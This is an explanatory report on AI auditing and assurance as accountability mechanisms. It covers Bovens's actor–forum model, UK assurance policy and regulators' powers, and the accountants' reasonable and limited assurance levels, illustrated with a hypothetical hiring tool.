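# Auditing and assurance as accountability mechanisms for AI systems

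## What audit, assurance and accountability mean

Auditing and assurance are ways of examining an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the findings to people who cannot examine it themselves. European and American lawmakers require such examinations for some systems, the British government promotes a market in them, and the largest AI developers have promised to undergo them. All of them present these examinations as a means to accountability, which requires somebody to answer for what an AI system does. They borrowed these terms from older fields that never agreed on their meanings.

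In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The September accord behind the pledge also did not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) had complained a month earlier in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also found only broad requirements and no means of enforcement. Under these terms, the auditor could be an accountant who reads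 the minutes of a company's safety meetings or a laboratory that spends months trying to make the model misbehave.

### Accountability as a relation

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good. Mark Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) cites a survey of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found that about 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term had the word in their titles and that most of them hardly used it again. In this loose sense, accountability is a virtue, something close to openness and a sense of responsibility, and people disagree about what it requires. Bovens distinguishes this from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement between two parties, and an observer can check whether it exists.

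*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a mechanism involving an actor and a forum. The actor may be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever can call the actor to answer, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation.

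Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think reporting, debate and a verdict are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because this distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. For the same reason, Bovens does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. A developer that posts a safety report on its website is transparent, but it is held to account only if a particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers.

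An assessment, meaning any audit or similar examination, mostly supplies information for accountability. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) built its policy on that point. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) classes evaluations as "accountability inputs", which feed into regulation, lawsuits and buyers' choices. The outputs are the consequences that regulators, courts and markets then impose. NTIA also cites a comment from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that "assessments are themselves not a form of accountability".

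Bovens lists audit offices, inspectors and chartered accountants among the possible forums. These bodies ask questions and reach a verdict as well as passing on facts. But many public audit offices cannot enforce their recommendations, and in Bovens's account they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible. An assessor may therefore inform, question and judge, but the accountability relation is still incomplete unless somebody with power over the actor reads the result. Bovens allows that the actor's obligation can be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as the example.

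### Four origins of the words

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to the official examination of spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, traces audits from there through the Middle Ages, when they tested the honesty of people who handled money, to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844. The Act required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders in large companies had handed their money to professional managers and wanted a check on them. From the 1980s, besides checking past transactions, auditors began to examine how companies managed their risks and to advise on improvements. Mökander adopts the accounting scholar Michael Power's view that the main product of a financial audit is comfort, even though auditors do look into possible fraud.

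The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) traced assurance as a service to accountancy in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), and said that fields such as cyber security and quality management later adapted it. Uganda's accountancy institute, ICPAU, notes in its *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements* that people commonly use the word "assurance" for any work that gives the recipient confidence, before it turns to the profession's stricter framework.

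Manufacturers and their customers worried instead about whether a product met its specification. This concern led to testing laboratories, certificates and the vocabulary of "conformity assessment", which means showing that something fulfils stated requirements. The international standards bodies that maintain this vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2020), trace it to a few terms that experts compiled to discuss certifying traditional manufactured goods with one another. It has since spread from products to services, organisations and people.

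Safety auditing began in the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where unions demanded better conditions and workplace safety audits became one way to hold employers to them. Mökander quotes a definition in which the safety auditor compares what a business does with what it claims to do and what the law requires. Much of the work concerns people and habits, because most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling, and comparatively few from a broken component. Engineers also gave "assurance" its own meaning. NTIA defines AI assurance as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" in a system, a phrase it traces to international standards for software assurance. Engineers often set out the grounds for this confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

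In the social sciences, by contrast, an audit is a field experiment in which the researcher varies one characteristic of otherwise similar people and records how others treat them. Social scientists have run these "audit studies" since the 1950s. Mökander cites one in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under black-sounding ones. The résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought the approach to AI in 2018, when they showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

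Mökander describes studies in this tradition as often adversarial, designed to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction, and sees a deep tension between them and the audits that professional firms sell. The studies do not aim to reassure anyone. The two kinds of auditor also have access to different evidence. Safety auditors rely on the cooperation of the firm they examine and often struggle to get the evidence they need. A researcher who sends in fake applications needs no cooperation, but sees only the outcomes and has little idea what caused them.

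### The parts of an assessment

An example shows what these traditions share. Suppose a company, the vendor, sells a tool that scores and ranks job applicants. An employer uses it to fill a vacancy, and a recruiter interviews the people near the top of the ranking. The employer chose the tool and pays for it, but the applicants, who had no say in that choice, are harmed when the ranking is wrong, often without knowing that software was involved.

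Any assessment of this tool involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being assessed, so the vendor answers for the software and the employer for how its recruiters use it. The assessor carries out the work. The user relies on the report, and might be the employer, a regulator or an applicants' association. Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the accountants' international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, assurance must aim to raise the confidence of users *other than* the responsible party, and consulting work does not count. A specialist who tests the tool privately and advises the vendor's engineers on repairs may do a lot of good, but has not given assurance in this sense.

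The same standard uses a separate term, "engaging party", for whoever hires the assessor. For the hiring tool, this might be the vendor, the employer or a public authority, and the choice affects what the assessor can see and who can end the contract.

The remaining parts concern the work itself, and CDEI takes its list of them from accountancy.

The *subject matter* is what the assessor examines. It could be the software, a year of its rankings, or the vendor's procedures for testing new versions. CDEI says the subject matter should be identifiable and that assessors should be able to evaluate it consistently.

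*Criteria* are the benchmarks used in an audit. "The tool should be fair" is too vague to serve as one without a specific measure, such as requiring the tool to recommend women at no less than a given fraction of the rate for men. The same software may well pass under one measure and fail under another.

*Evidence* has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. A million rankings of computer-generated applications would be plenty of evidence but might still reveal little about real applicants.

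The *conclusion* is what the assessor is willing to state in writing. Accountants state their conclusions at one of two levels of confidence, "reasonable" or "limited".

The résumé experiment had these parts too and lacked only a client, although accountants would not call it an engagement. The employers were the responsible parties, and the researchers were the assessors. The criterion was equal treatment of equal résumés, the evidence was a count of callbacks, and the users were the published paper's readers.

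Much of the trouble with assessments arises when readers overlook one of the parts. Desai describes a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls within a narrow scope. The firm runs the agreed tests and reports favourably. Nobody has lied, but customers mistake the subject matter of the report and take it as an endorsement of the whole system.

### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

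People in product certification classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A vendor testing its own ranking tool is doing a first-party assessment. An employer trying the tool before buying it is doing a second-party assessment, because a customer is outside the vendor but has an interest of its own. A third party is independent of both. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a notice from the British standards body, treats all three as able to do conformity assessment.

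CDEI judged that first- and second-party assurance will often be too weak to justify trust, because the companies in the supply chain have business interests in the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that organisations rarely share internal audit results externally. However, internal teams can get involved early, while developers can still change the design easily.

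The terms "second party" and "third party" are not used consistently. NTIA writes of a "contracted second party", which makes an auditor paid by the vendor a second party, but a certifier would call the same firm a third party if it were otherwise independent. The "external auditors" in the December pledge could be either, since they are outside the company and presumably paid by it.

The activities also differ, as the hiring tool shows. *Testing* means running a set procedure and recording the result, such as putting ten thousand applications through the tool and comparing the scores of men and women. *Inspection* relies more on the examiner's judgement. Someone visits the employer, looks at how the recruiters have configured the tool, and decides whether the arrangement meets the requirements. CDEI defines *certification* as an independent body's attestation that a product, service, organisation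 or person has met objective standards. It is usually based on tests or inspections, but the buyer sees only the certificate.

In *accreditation*, an accreditation body examines the certifier or the laboratory and vouches for its competence and impartiality. It does not examine the ranking tool, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited" tool has confused accreditation with certification. A certificate from an unaccredited body may be no more reliable than the vendor's own word.

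### Two questions about the hiring tool

When an employer's lawyer asks a vendor whether an AI system has been audited, or a manager asks whether it is assured, either could mean any of the following. Some of the labels are CDEI's names for assessment techniques.

| What the person may want to know | What an assessor would examine | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool pick good candidates? (performance testing) | Scores set against later performance in the job | Whether it fails one group more than another |
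| Do its rankings disadvantage a group? (bias audit) | Rates of selection by sex, race or age | Groups nobody measured, and whether the tool is any use |
| Does it treat matched applicants alike? (audit study) | Invented applications that differ only in a name | Why the scores differ, if they do |
| Does its use comply with the law? (compliance audit) | Records, notices to applicants, company policies | Harms that the law does not cover |
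| Does the vendor manage its work properly? (process audit) | Testing routines, handling of complaints, who signs off a new version | Whether the version on sale works |
| Does it meet a recognised standard? (certification) | The tool or the vendor, against the text of the standard | Whether the standard covers the employer's concern |
| Is there a sound argument for using it here? (assurance case) | The vendor's claims, its evidence, and the steps between them | Anything the argument's writers failed to think of |

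Calling an AI tool "audited" means only that an audit took place, so a vendor can truthfully use the word for a tool that failed. "Assured" normally implies a favourable result, but it may refer either to an assessor's work or to someone's confidence in the tool. An employer can feel that confidence just from reading the vendor's marketing.

A rejected applicant would also want to know who has to explain the ranking to them, and what happens to that person or organization if the explanation is bad. The table does not include this question.

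## The UK position: assurance is the general term and audit is one technique

When CDEI drew up Britain's policy on AI assurance in 2021, it started with buyers, such as employers, more than with people such as rejected applicants. CDEI argued that buyers who cannot check an AI system against agreed criteria will struggle to trust it and may not use it. It wanted a market of firms to do this checking, and it called their services assurance. Some of these services have "audit" in their names.

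### Justified trust

CDEI distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. An employer might trust a tool that ranks people badly, or refuse a good tool and lose the benefit of it, and CDEI counts both as failures. The aim of assurance is "justified trust", which exists when people trust a system that deserves it.

Establishing trust in an AI system involves finding out whether it is trustworthy and explaining the evidence to people with very different levels of knowledge. A vendor's test results may satisfy its engineers but mean nothing to a recruiter, while a seal on the vendor's website is easy to understand but may not be based on any tests. CDEI uses "assurance" for anything that helps with these two jobs, which is why the term is so broad.

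CDEI arranged the techniques on a spectrum, according to how exactly an assessor can measure what is being assessed. Impact assessment is at one end. Canada's government, for instance, makes its departments answer 48 questions about the risks of their automated decision systems and 33 about ways to reduce them, and the answers produce a score. Much of this depends on judgement, since assessors cannot observe harms that have not happened yet. Formal verification is at the other end. It uses mathematics to prove that software satisfies a requirement, and it only works if the requirement can be stated exactly. CDEI gives fairness as an example of a requirement that formal verification cannot guarantee.

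Bias audits and compliance audits fall in the middle of the range, alongside certification, performance testing and several other techniques. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs to see whether it treats some people unfairly. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations and the law. CDEI counts a regulator's inspection as a compliance audit, so a government inspector and a hired consultant can both carry one out.

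Bias audits and compliance audits have little in common except the name. CDEI's example of a bias audit is Etiq AI, a software platform that an insurer's or lender's own data scientists can use to look for bias. Its example of a compliance audit is ForHumanity's framework for independent auditors, in which every rule must have a yes-or-no answer. An employer can get a good deal of assurance without either kind of audit, for example from an impact assessment and performance tests.

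The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which later ran the policy, continued to treat audit as one assurance technique among several. The OECD's summary of DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* lists bias audits and compliance audits alongside risk assessments, impact assessments and formal verification. It also reports DSIT's advice to combine several techniques over a system's life.

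### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), which CDEI published eight months before its roadmap, uses a simpler scheme that divides the methods into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing set of standards. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do.

For the hiring tool, a compliance question might be whether the vendor deletes applicants' data when its policy requires. A risk question might be what could go wrong when a particular hospital uses the tool to hire nurses. Even if no standard mentions career gaps, someone looking into the risk question might notice that the tool marks applicants down for any gap, which hurts people who took time off to raise children.

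CDEI complained that people used "audit" loosely for both families, and it thought the confusion caused practical problems. Some people wanted impact assessments to establish compliance, which turned a simple check into a long and burdensome exercise. Others talked about audits as if a check against fixed standards could achieve much more ambitious goals.

The division between compliance and risk assurance also affects who may do the work. CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance, both to set the standards and to check against them, because compliance assurance is meant to show other people that a system is trustworthy. In risk assurance, an outsider can contribute expertise or a different perspective, but CDEI did not think independence strictly necessary. The judgement ultimately belongs to the person doing the assessment, who may well be an executive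 of the company.

CDEI classed the bias audit as risk assurance, which doesn't need an outside assessor, yet explained it with an experiment in which outside social scientists sent employers matching CVs under different names to detect discrimination. A bias audit can also be a check against a standard. If a law required a tool to select women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, measuring the two rates would be such a check, and by CDEI's own reasoning it should need an independent assessor. The distinction between risk assurance and checks against a standard is therefore more useful for sorting questions about a system than for sorting techniques, since people can use the same technique to answer either kind of question.

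CDEI recognised that the standards for compliance assurance were mostly missing. It doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted everywhere, and suggested several commonly accepted measures that people could choose from to suit the context. It compared this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gave companies a common language for privacy risks without a clear test to pass or fail. But unless someone else chooses the measure, a vendor could pick one that makes its system look good.

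CDEI wanted developers to run their own impact assessments and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. It wanted an outside body to then test that work against standards. CDEI hoped that the prospect of this outside check would also make developers more careful in their internal work.

### NTIA's stricter use of "audit"

The American agency NTIA used the terms the same way in 2024. It drew on CDEI's roadmap for its definition of AI assurance and called an audit "an assurance tool" marked by precision and independence.

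NTIA was stricter than CDEI about who counts as an auditor. It acknowledged that companies can audit their own systems, but reserved the word "audit" for independent evaluations to distinguish them from other evaluations. When an insurer's data scientists check their own model with bias-testing software, they are doing a bias audit in CDEI's terms but only an evaluation in NTIA's.

NTIA was more flexible about what an audit covers. The auditor may verify the developer's claims, or may disregard them and assess how trustworthy the system is. If a vendor claims only that its tool processes applications quickly, it could do well in an audit of its claims even if the tool ranks applicants badly. NTIA also treated "audit" as a broader term than "conformity assessment".

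### The 2025 roadmap

In September 2025 DSIT turned CDEI's ideas into an industrial policy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that in 2024 the country had more than 524 AI assurance companies, which employed an estimated 12,500 people. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy, a figure that could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. The government said the UK market was bigger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany or France.

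That forecast implies growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. It assumes that the barriers to widespread use of AI come down, so it is partly a forecast about AI. The count of companies is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the government estimated that there were 161 UK-based assurance firms, based on a November 2024 analysis, and did not explain the difference. It conceded that third-party firms, the ones it wanted to help, were a fairly small part of the market.

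The government named four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Buyers cannot easily tell whether AI assurance is good quality. People can obtain certificates in AI assurance, but their value is hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them. The government cited a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

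Firms also struggle to recruit. The work needs some mix of knowledge of machine learning, law and standards, but nobody has settled on the right mix, so firms mostly train their own staff.

Access to information may be the most awkward barrier, because the people withholding it are often the assessor's own clients. They worry about trade secrets, put delivery dates first or do not realise that their systems are risky. Some are unsure what an assessor needs and fear handing over too much. Needs vary, since one assessor may have to look inside the model while another can work from documents about how the company runs it. The government pointed to possible remedies, such as a pilot by its AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which outsiders could evaluate a system inside a secure environment. It proposed no right of access, but would start by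 mapping what assessors need, with guidelines for clients.

The barrier to innovation is that more capable AI will need new methods of assessment, and the market offers weak incentives to develop them.

### Three ways to raise quality

To help buyers find good assurance, the government considered vouching for the people who do the work, the methods they use or the firms that employ them. Certifying AI products was out of scope. Even if the policy succeeds, an employer will learn from a quality mark only that a competent person examined the hiring tool, and will still have to read that person's report to find out what they concluded.

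Process certification would let a firm prove that it carries out an assurance method, such as a bias audit, in a recognised way. The government thought the market was not ready, because the technical standards are new and few firms use them. Assurers also combine methods to suit each client, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on the best practice when they do not. The government was also worried about cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the expense.

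Vouching for firms means having UKAS accredit them. It is hard to write general requirements for firms that sell very different services, with only a few standards to draw on.

The government therefore chose to start with the people who do assurance. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model of how a young technical field could set professional standards. But the government thought it was too early for a regulated professional body. It would first convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need. A certificate or register could come later.

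Auditing might be the first specialism to have its own certificate, because it is relatively mature and independent verification matters so much. An auditor would then be one kind of assurance professional.

AI auditing would be a broad specialism, though. In research for the roadmap, DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Some would mostly review how a company governs its AI and others would test the models, so "audit" again covers both of the families that CDEI had tried to separate.

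Accountants welcomed the plan and pointed out that they already had standards for this kind of work. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountancy institute's head of technology policy, said that ISAE 3000 can apply to AI assurance but left open whether it is enough on its own.

The government also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The sum is about 1% of what the market added to the economy in 2024. The emphasis has changed since DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop bias audits for hospitals, recruiters, banks and universities.

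### The policy in 2026

The consortium, chaired by BCS, started work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes how the members divided the work. BCS leads on building the profession. The National Physical Laboratory and AISI deal with measurement and innovation. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs an advisory group for companies that build, buy and deploy AI.

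Some of the companies that auditors will examine are therefore helping to decide what an auditor should know and ask for. These companies understand how businesses use AI, and they may cooperate more readily with rules they helped to write. Critics of audit markets would expect them to ask for undemanding rules. techUK itself acknowledged that there is an appetite for assurance but not yet a profession that can credibly deliver it. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* that BCS called in September for the wider AI industry to professionalise as well.

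Separately, UKAS has been preparing to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Around the time of the roadmap, UKAS named seven certification bodies close to accreditation and said twelve more were applying. The seven included BSI's certification arm and Schellman, the firm Desai runs. A hiring vendor could earn this certificate without the certifier or UKAS testing its tool's rankings.

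The government also provides tools for organisations that want to assess themselves. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, covers a tool for companies, especially small ones, that find the existing standards hard to follow. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is for people who design, buy or deliver AI products. It comes with a workbook, and CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, a page of resources for officials, presents it as an aid for government teams. In CDEI's terms, using the toolkit is risk assurance, which needs no independent assessor, so the toolkit does little for the third-party assurance market.

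By then DSIT, the ministry behind the roadmap, no longer existed. Andy Burnham abolished it in July 2026, the month he succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. The announcement did not mention AI assurance. In September ministers admitted that a few of DSIT's policy areas had still not been assigned to a department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Responsibility for AI growth went to the business department, which would be a natural place for assurance policy because that policy is about a market.

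The new government appears to be keeping the policy, though it has said little about it. At the end of November, techUK described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" (Buckley, 2026, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*). But techUK is one of the roadmap's delivery partners, and its statement does not commit ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, served at DSIT under Starmer and now attends Cabinet, which makes an abrupt reversal less likely. Yet he did not mention the roadmap when he told Parliament in October how the government would deal with the risks of advanced AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess those risks, and he pointed to AISI's own testing instead of private assurance firms.

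### What regulators can compel

Vendors can ignore the roadmap because everything in it is voluntary, but they have less choice when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, scrutinises them.

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can audit an organisation with its consent. If the organisation does not agree, the ICO can serve an assessment notice, which obliges the organisation to let ICO staff onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, let them watch how it handles personal data and make people available for interview. The ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing. If the assessors find a breach, the ICO can order the organisation to change its practices and can fine it.

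In November 2024 the ICO published the results of its audits of companies much like the imaginary vendor, which supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity, sometimes just from their names, instead of asking them. Some vendors had collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, fully or in part.

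These audits were consensual, so they show what a regulator can find when companies cooperate. A vendor with more to hide might have declined. The audits are still good evidence of what assurance driven by buyers' demand could miss. A recruiter who wants to filter candidates by a protected characteristic has no reason to complain about a tool that allows it, and the candidates harmed by the filtering are not the vendor's customers.

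The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO more powers. An assessment notice can now require an organisation to commission a report on a subject the ICO specifies. The organisation nominates someone to write the report and pays for it, but the ICO has to approve the writer and can choose someone else if the nominee is unsuitable. The Act also lets the ICO summon people to answer questions. Its data protection provisions are all in force, according to a notice in the ICO's *AI and data protection risk toolkit*.

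Parliament took the idea of the commissioned report from financial regulation. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to demand a report by a "skilled person", usually someone from an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The FCA can appoint this person itself or approve one chosen by the regulated firm, which pays in either case. The FCA could use this power to have an outsider examine the model a bank uses to decide who gets a loan.

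Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a similar power under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can commission a skilled person to report on whether an online service is breaking its duties or is at risk of doing so. Ofcom must obtain such a report before it can order a service to use particular technology to detect terrorist or child abuse material. The Act also gives Ofcom a power of "audit", which here means that Ofcom's own staff go in and inspect.

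These reports would fit within CDEI's idea of assurance. They differ from the services in the roadmap because a regulator requires the work, sets the questions and receives the answers. The assessor may come from a consulting firm that also sells voluntary assurance, and the company under examination may pay for both. But the company cannot cancel the required work if the early findings are bad, and the regulator, which is the forum in Bovens's terms, can penalise the company after reading the report.

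### Who must be assessed, and what follows

The obvious objection to the roadmap is that a bigger and better assurance market does not oblige anyone to buy assurance. The roadmap does not list systems that need an assessment before use, or specify what should happen after an unfavourable assessment and whether anyone besides the client should be told.

Two parliamentary committees have made versions of this complaint about British AI policy as a whole. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the government for focusing on growth, though it acknowledged that the government had reduced some risks, especially to national security. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which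 often have less power to prevent harm. It asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

Supporters of the market would answer that customers can make assessments compulsory without a law. techUK reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. Losing a large contract over a bad audit may harm a vendor more than receiving a warning letter from a regulator.

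But this only works where the buyer cares about the same harm as the person who suffers it. In an electricity network their interests may be fairly close, because neither the operator nor its customers want a blackout. Even there, Buckley wants the government to map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it, and to set clearer expectations for each sector. An assurer cannot check a system that nobody has recorded. The ICO's findings suggest that in hiring, the interests of buyers and applicants can differ widely.

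The regulators' powers meet much of the objection in the areas they cover. The ICO can require a hiring vendor to undergo an assessment, whatever the vendor's customers think, and can act on the result. But it does not have to, and vendors do not need its approval before selling their products. It also has to choose a few targets from a very large number of organisations. A rejected applicant can complain to the ICO but cannot make it carry out an audit. Each regulator is also limited to the law it enforces. The ICO can ask whether a tool handles personal data fairly, and the FCA can ask whether a bank treats borrowers properly, but neither has a general power to ask whether an AI system is safe.

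That matters most for the largest developers. The ICO can investigate what personal data went into a frontier model, but data protection law does not equip it to decide whether the model could help someone attack a power station. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and the expertise to test for that, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Narayan confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with the developers and the US government.

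In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims, a legal power to obtain models, and a power to restrict or stop a model's release. The committee praised AISI's work but noted that AISI is not a regulator. If AISI judged a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, voluntary cooperation would not guarantee that anyone acted. The committee thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, but it did not expect the market to fill these gaps.

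Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose using government spending to strengthen the assurance market. AISI would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. Public bodies would then have a list of suppliers to hire from, which would create demand for good assessors. The government could also refuse to buy a system that failed its assessment, but this would give it no leverage over developers that don't sell to it.

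## The accountancy position: assurance is the confidence an auditor's conclusion gives

For accountants, assurance is the confidence readers gain when an independent professional has weighed the evidence and signed a written conclusion. An audit is one kind of work that ends in such a conclusion. This meaning is narrower than that of CDEI, a British government body, which used "assurance" for anything that helps people judge whether an AI system deserves their trust, and that can include a vendor's own tests. The European Union uses the accountants' terms in its law on the largest online platforms, and auditors have published their reports every year since late 2024, so there is now some evidence of how well accountants' methods work on algorithms.

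### What makes work an assurance engagement

Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's assurance standard, the assessor gathers evidence and gives a conclusion about "subject matter information", which is the result of measuring something against criteria. For the hiring tool, the subject matter is the tool itself, and the subject matter information could be the vendor's published figure for how often the tool recommends women compared with men.

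An accountant can therefore reach a favourable conclusion about the information even if the tool performs badly. A company can make a loss and still receive a clean audit opinion, as long as its accounts report the loss correctly. Similarly, an accountant could confirm a vendor's figure showing that its tool recommends women at only 60% of the rate for men.

In that example, the vendor does the measuring and the accountant checks the result. Accountants call this an attestation engagement. Assurance also includes direct engagements, in which the accountant does the measuring too.

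Before accepting the work, the accountant must consider whether a proper conclusion will be possible. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. The accountant must also expect to get the necessary evidence. If the client wants restrictions that would prevent a conclusion, the accountant must refuse the job unless the law requires accepting it.

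An accountant cannot make up for unsuitable criteria by offering a lower level of assurance, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. The law sometimes requires the accountant to go ahead anyway, but the accountant may not then state in the report that the work followed ISAE 3000.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants try to reduce "engagement risk", the risk of giving the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material error (one big enough to matter to its readers). They do not promise certainty. They bring this risk down to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance, but do less work and accept more risk for limited assurance.

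The risk has three components, which auditing textbooks often multiply together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vendor's first calculation is wrong (inherent risk), a 40% chance that the vendor's own checks miss the error (control risk), and a 10% chance that the accountant's tests miss it too (detection risk). The chance of an undetected error is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. The accountant directly influences only detection risk, so they need to do more testing when the vendor's checks are poor. Accountants rarely have such numbers in real engagements, and the IAASB treats estimating the risk as professional judgement.

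The two levels differ in the work as well as in the wording of the conclusion:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own checks | The accountant evaluates their design and confirms, by more than asking staff, that the vendor uses them | The accountant considers how the vendor produced the figure |
| Evidence | More items, and tests of whether the vendor's checks work when the conclusion depends on them | Fewer items, with more weight on interviews and on comparing totals |
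| A sign of serious error | The accountant reassesses the risk and changes the plan | The accountant does extra work until it is clear whether the error is serious |
| A favourable conclusion | "In our opinion", the vendor has complied with the law in all material respects | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it has not |

The value of a limited assurance conclusion depends on how thorough the accountant's work was. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The accountant therefore has to summarise the work in the report, usually in more detail than for reasonable assurance, and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Four proposed AI Assurance Levels would divide the range more finely for frontier developers.

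An accountant who finds a material error, or cannot get enough evidence, has to modify the conclusion. A qualified conclusion is favourable "except for" the problem. An adverse conclusion is unfavourable as a whole. In a disclaimer, the accountant gives no conclusion because too much evidence is missing.

### Work that ends without a conclusion

Besides consulting, accountants exclude from assurance a kind of testing that many people would call an audit. Suppose the vendor pays a firm to put ten thousand applications through the tool and report the selection rates. This is an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the client and the firm agree on the procedure in advance and the firm reports the results.

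The numbers may be accurate, but nobody has taken responsibility for deciding whether ten thousand applications were enough or whether they resembled real ones. In an assurance engagement, the accountant decides how much testing is needed to support the conclusion, and must test further if something looks wrong.

For this reason, much technical work on AI does not count as assurance under the accountants' definition. A red team that reports how many of its attacks succeeded gives readers facts and leaves them to judge those facts themselves. An expert may well learn more from them than from an accountant's opinion, but a recruiter or a minister probably will not. The definition is designed for readers who need someone else to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

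### Audits of AI on the accountants' model

ForHumanity, the non-profit whose yes-or-no audit rules CDEI cited, wants people to stop using "audit" and "assurance" loosely. Its *Taxonomy* distinguishes a casual "audit", meaning any deep look at an algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, from capitalised Audit and Assurance, which refer to the established principles of financial auditing. ForHumanity complains that people in AI ethics have borrowed the terms without the principles, which confuses both the public and the companies that own the algorithms.

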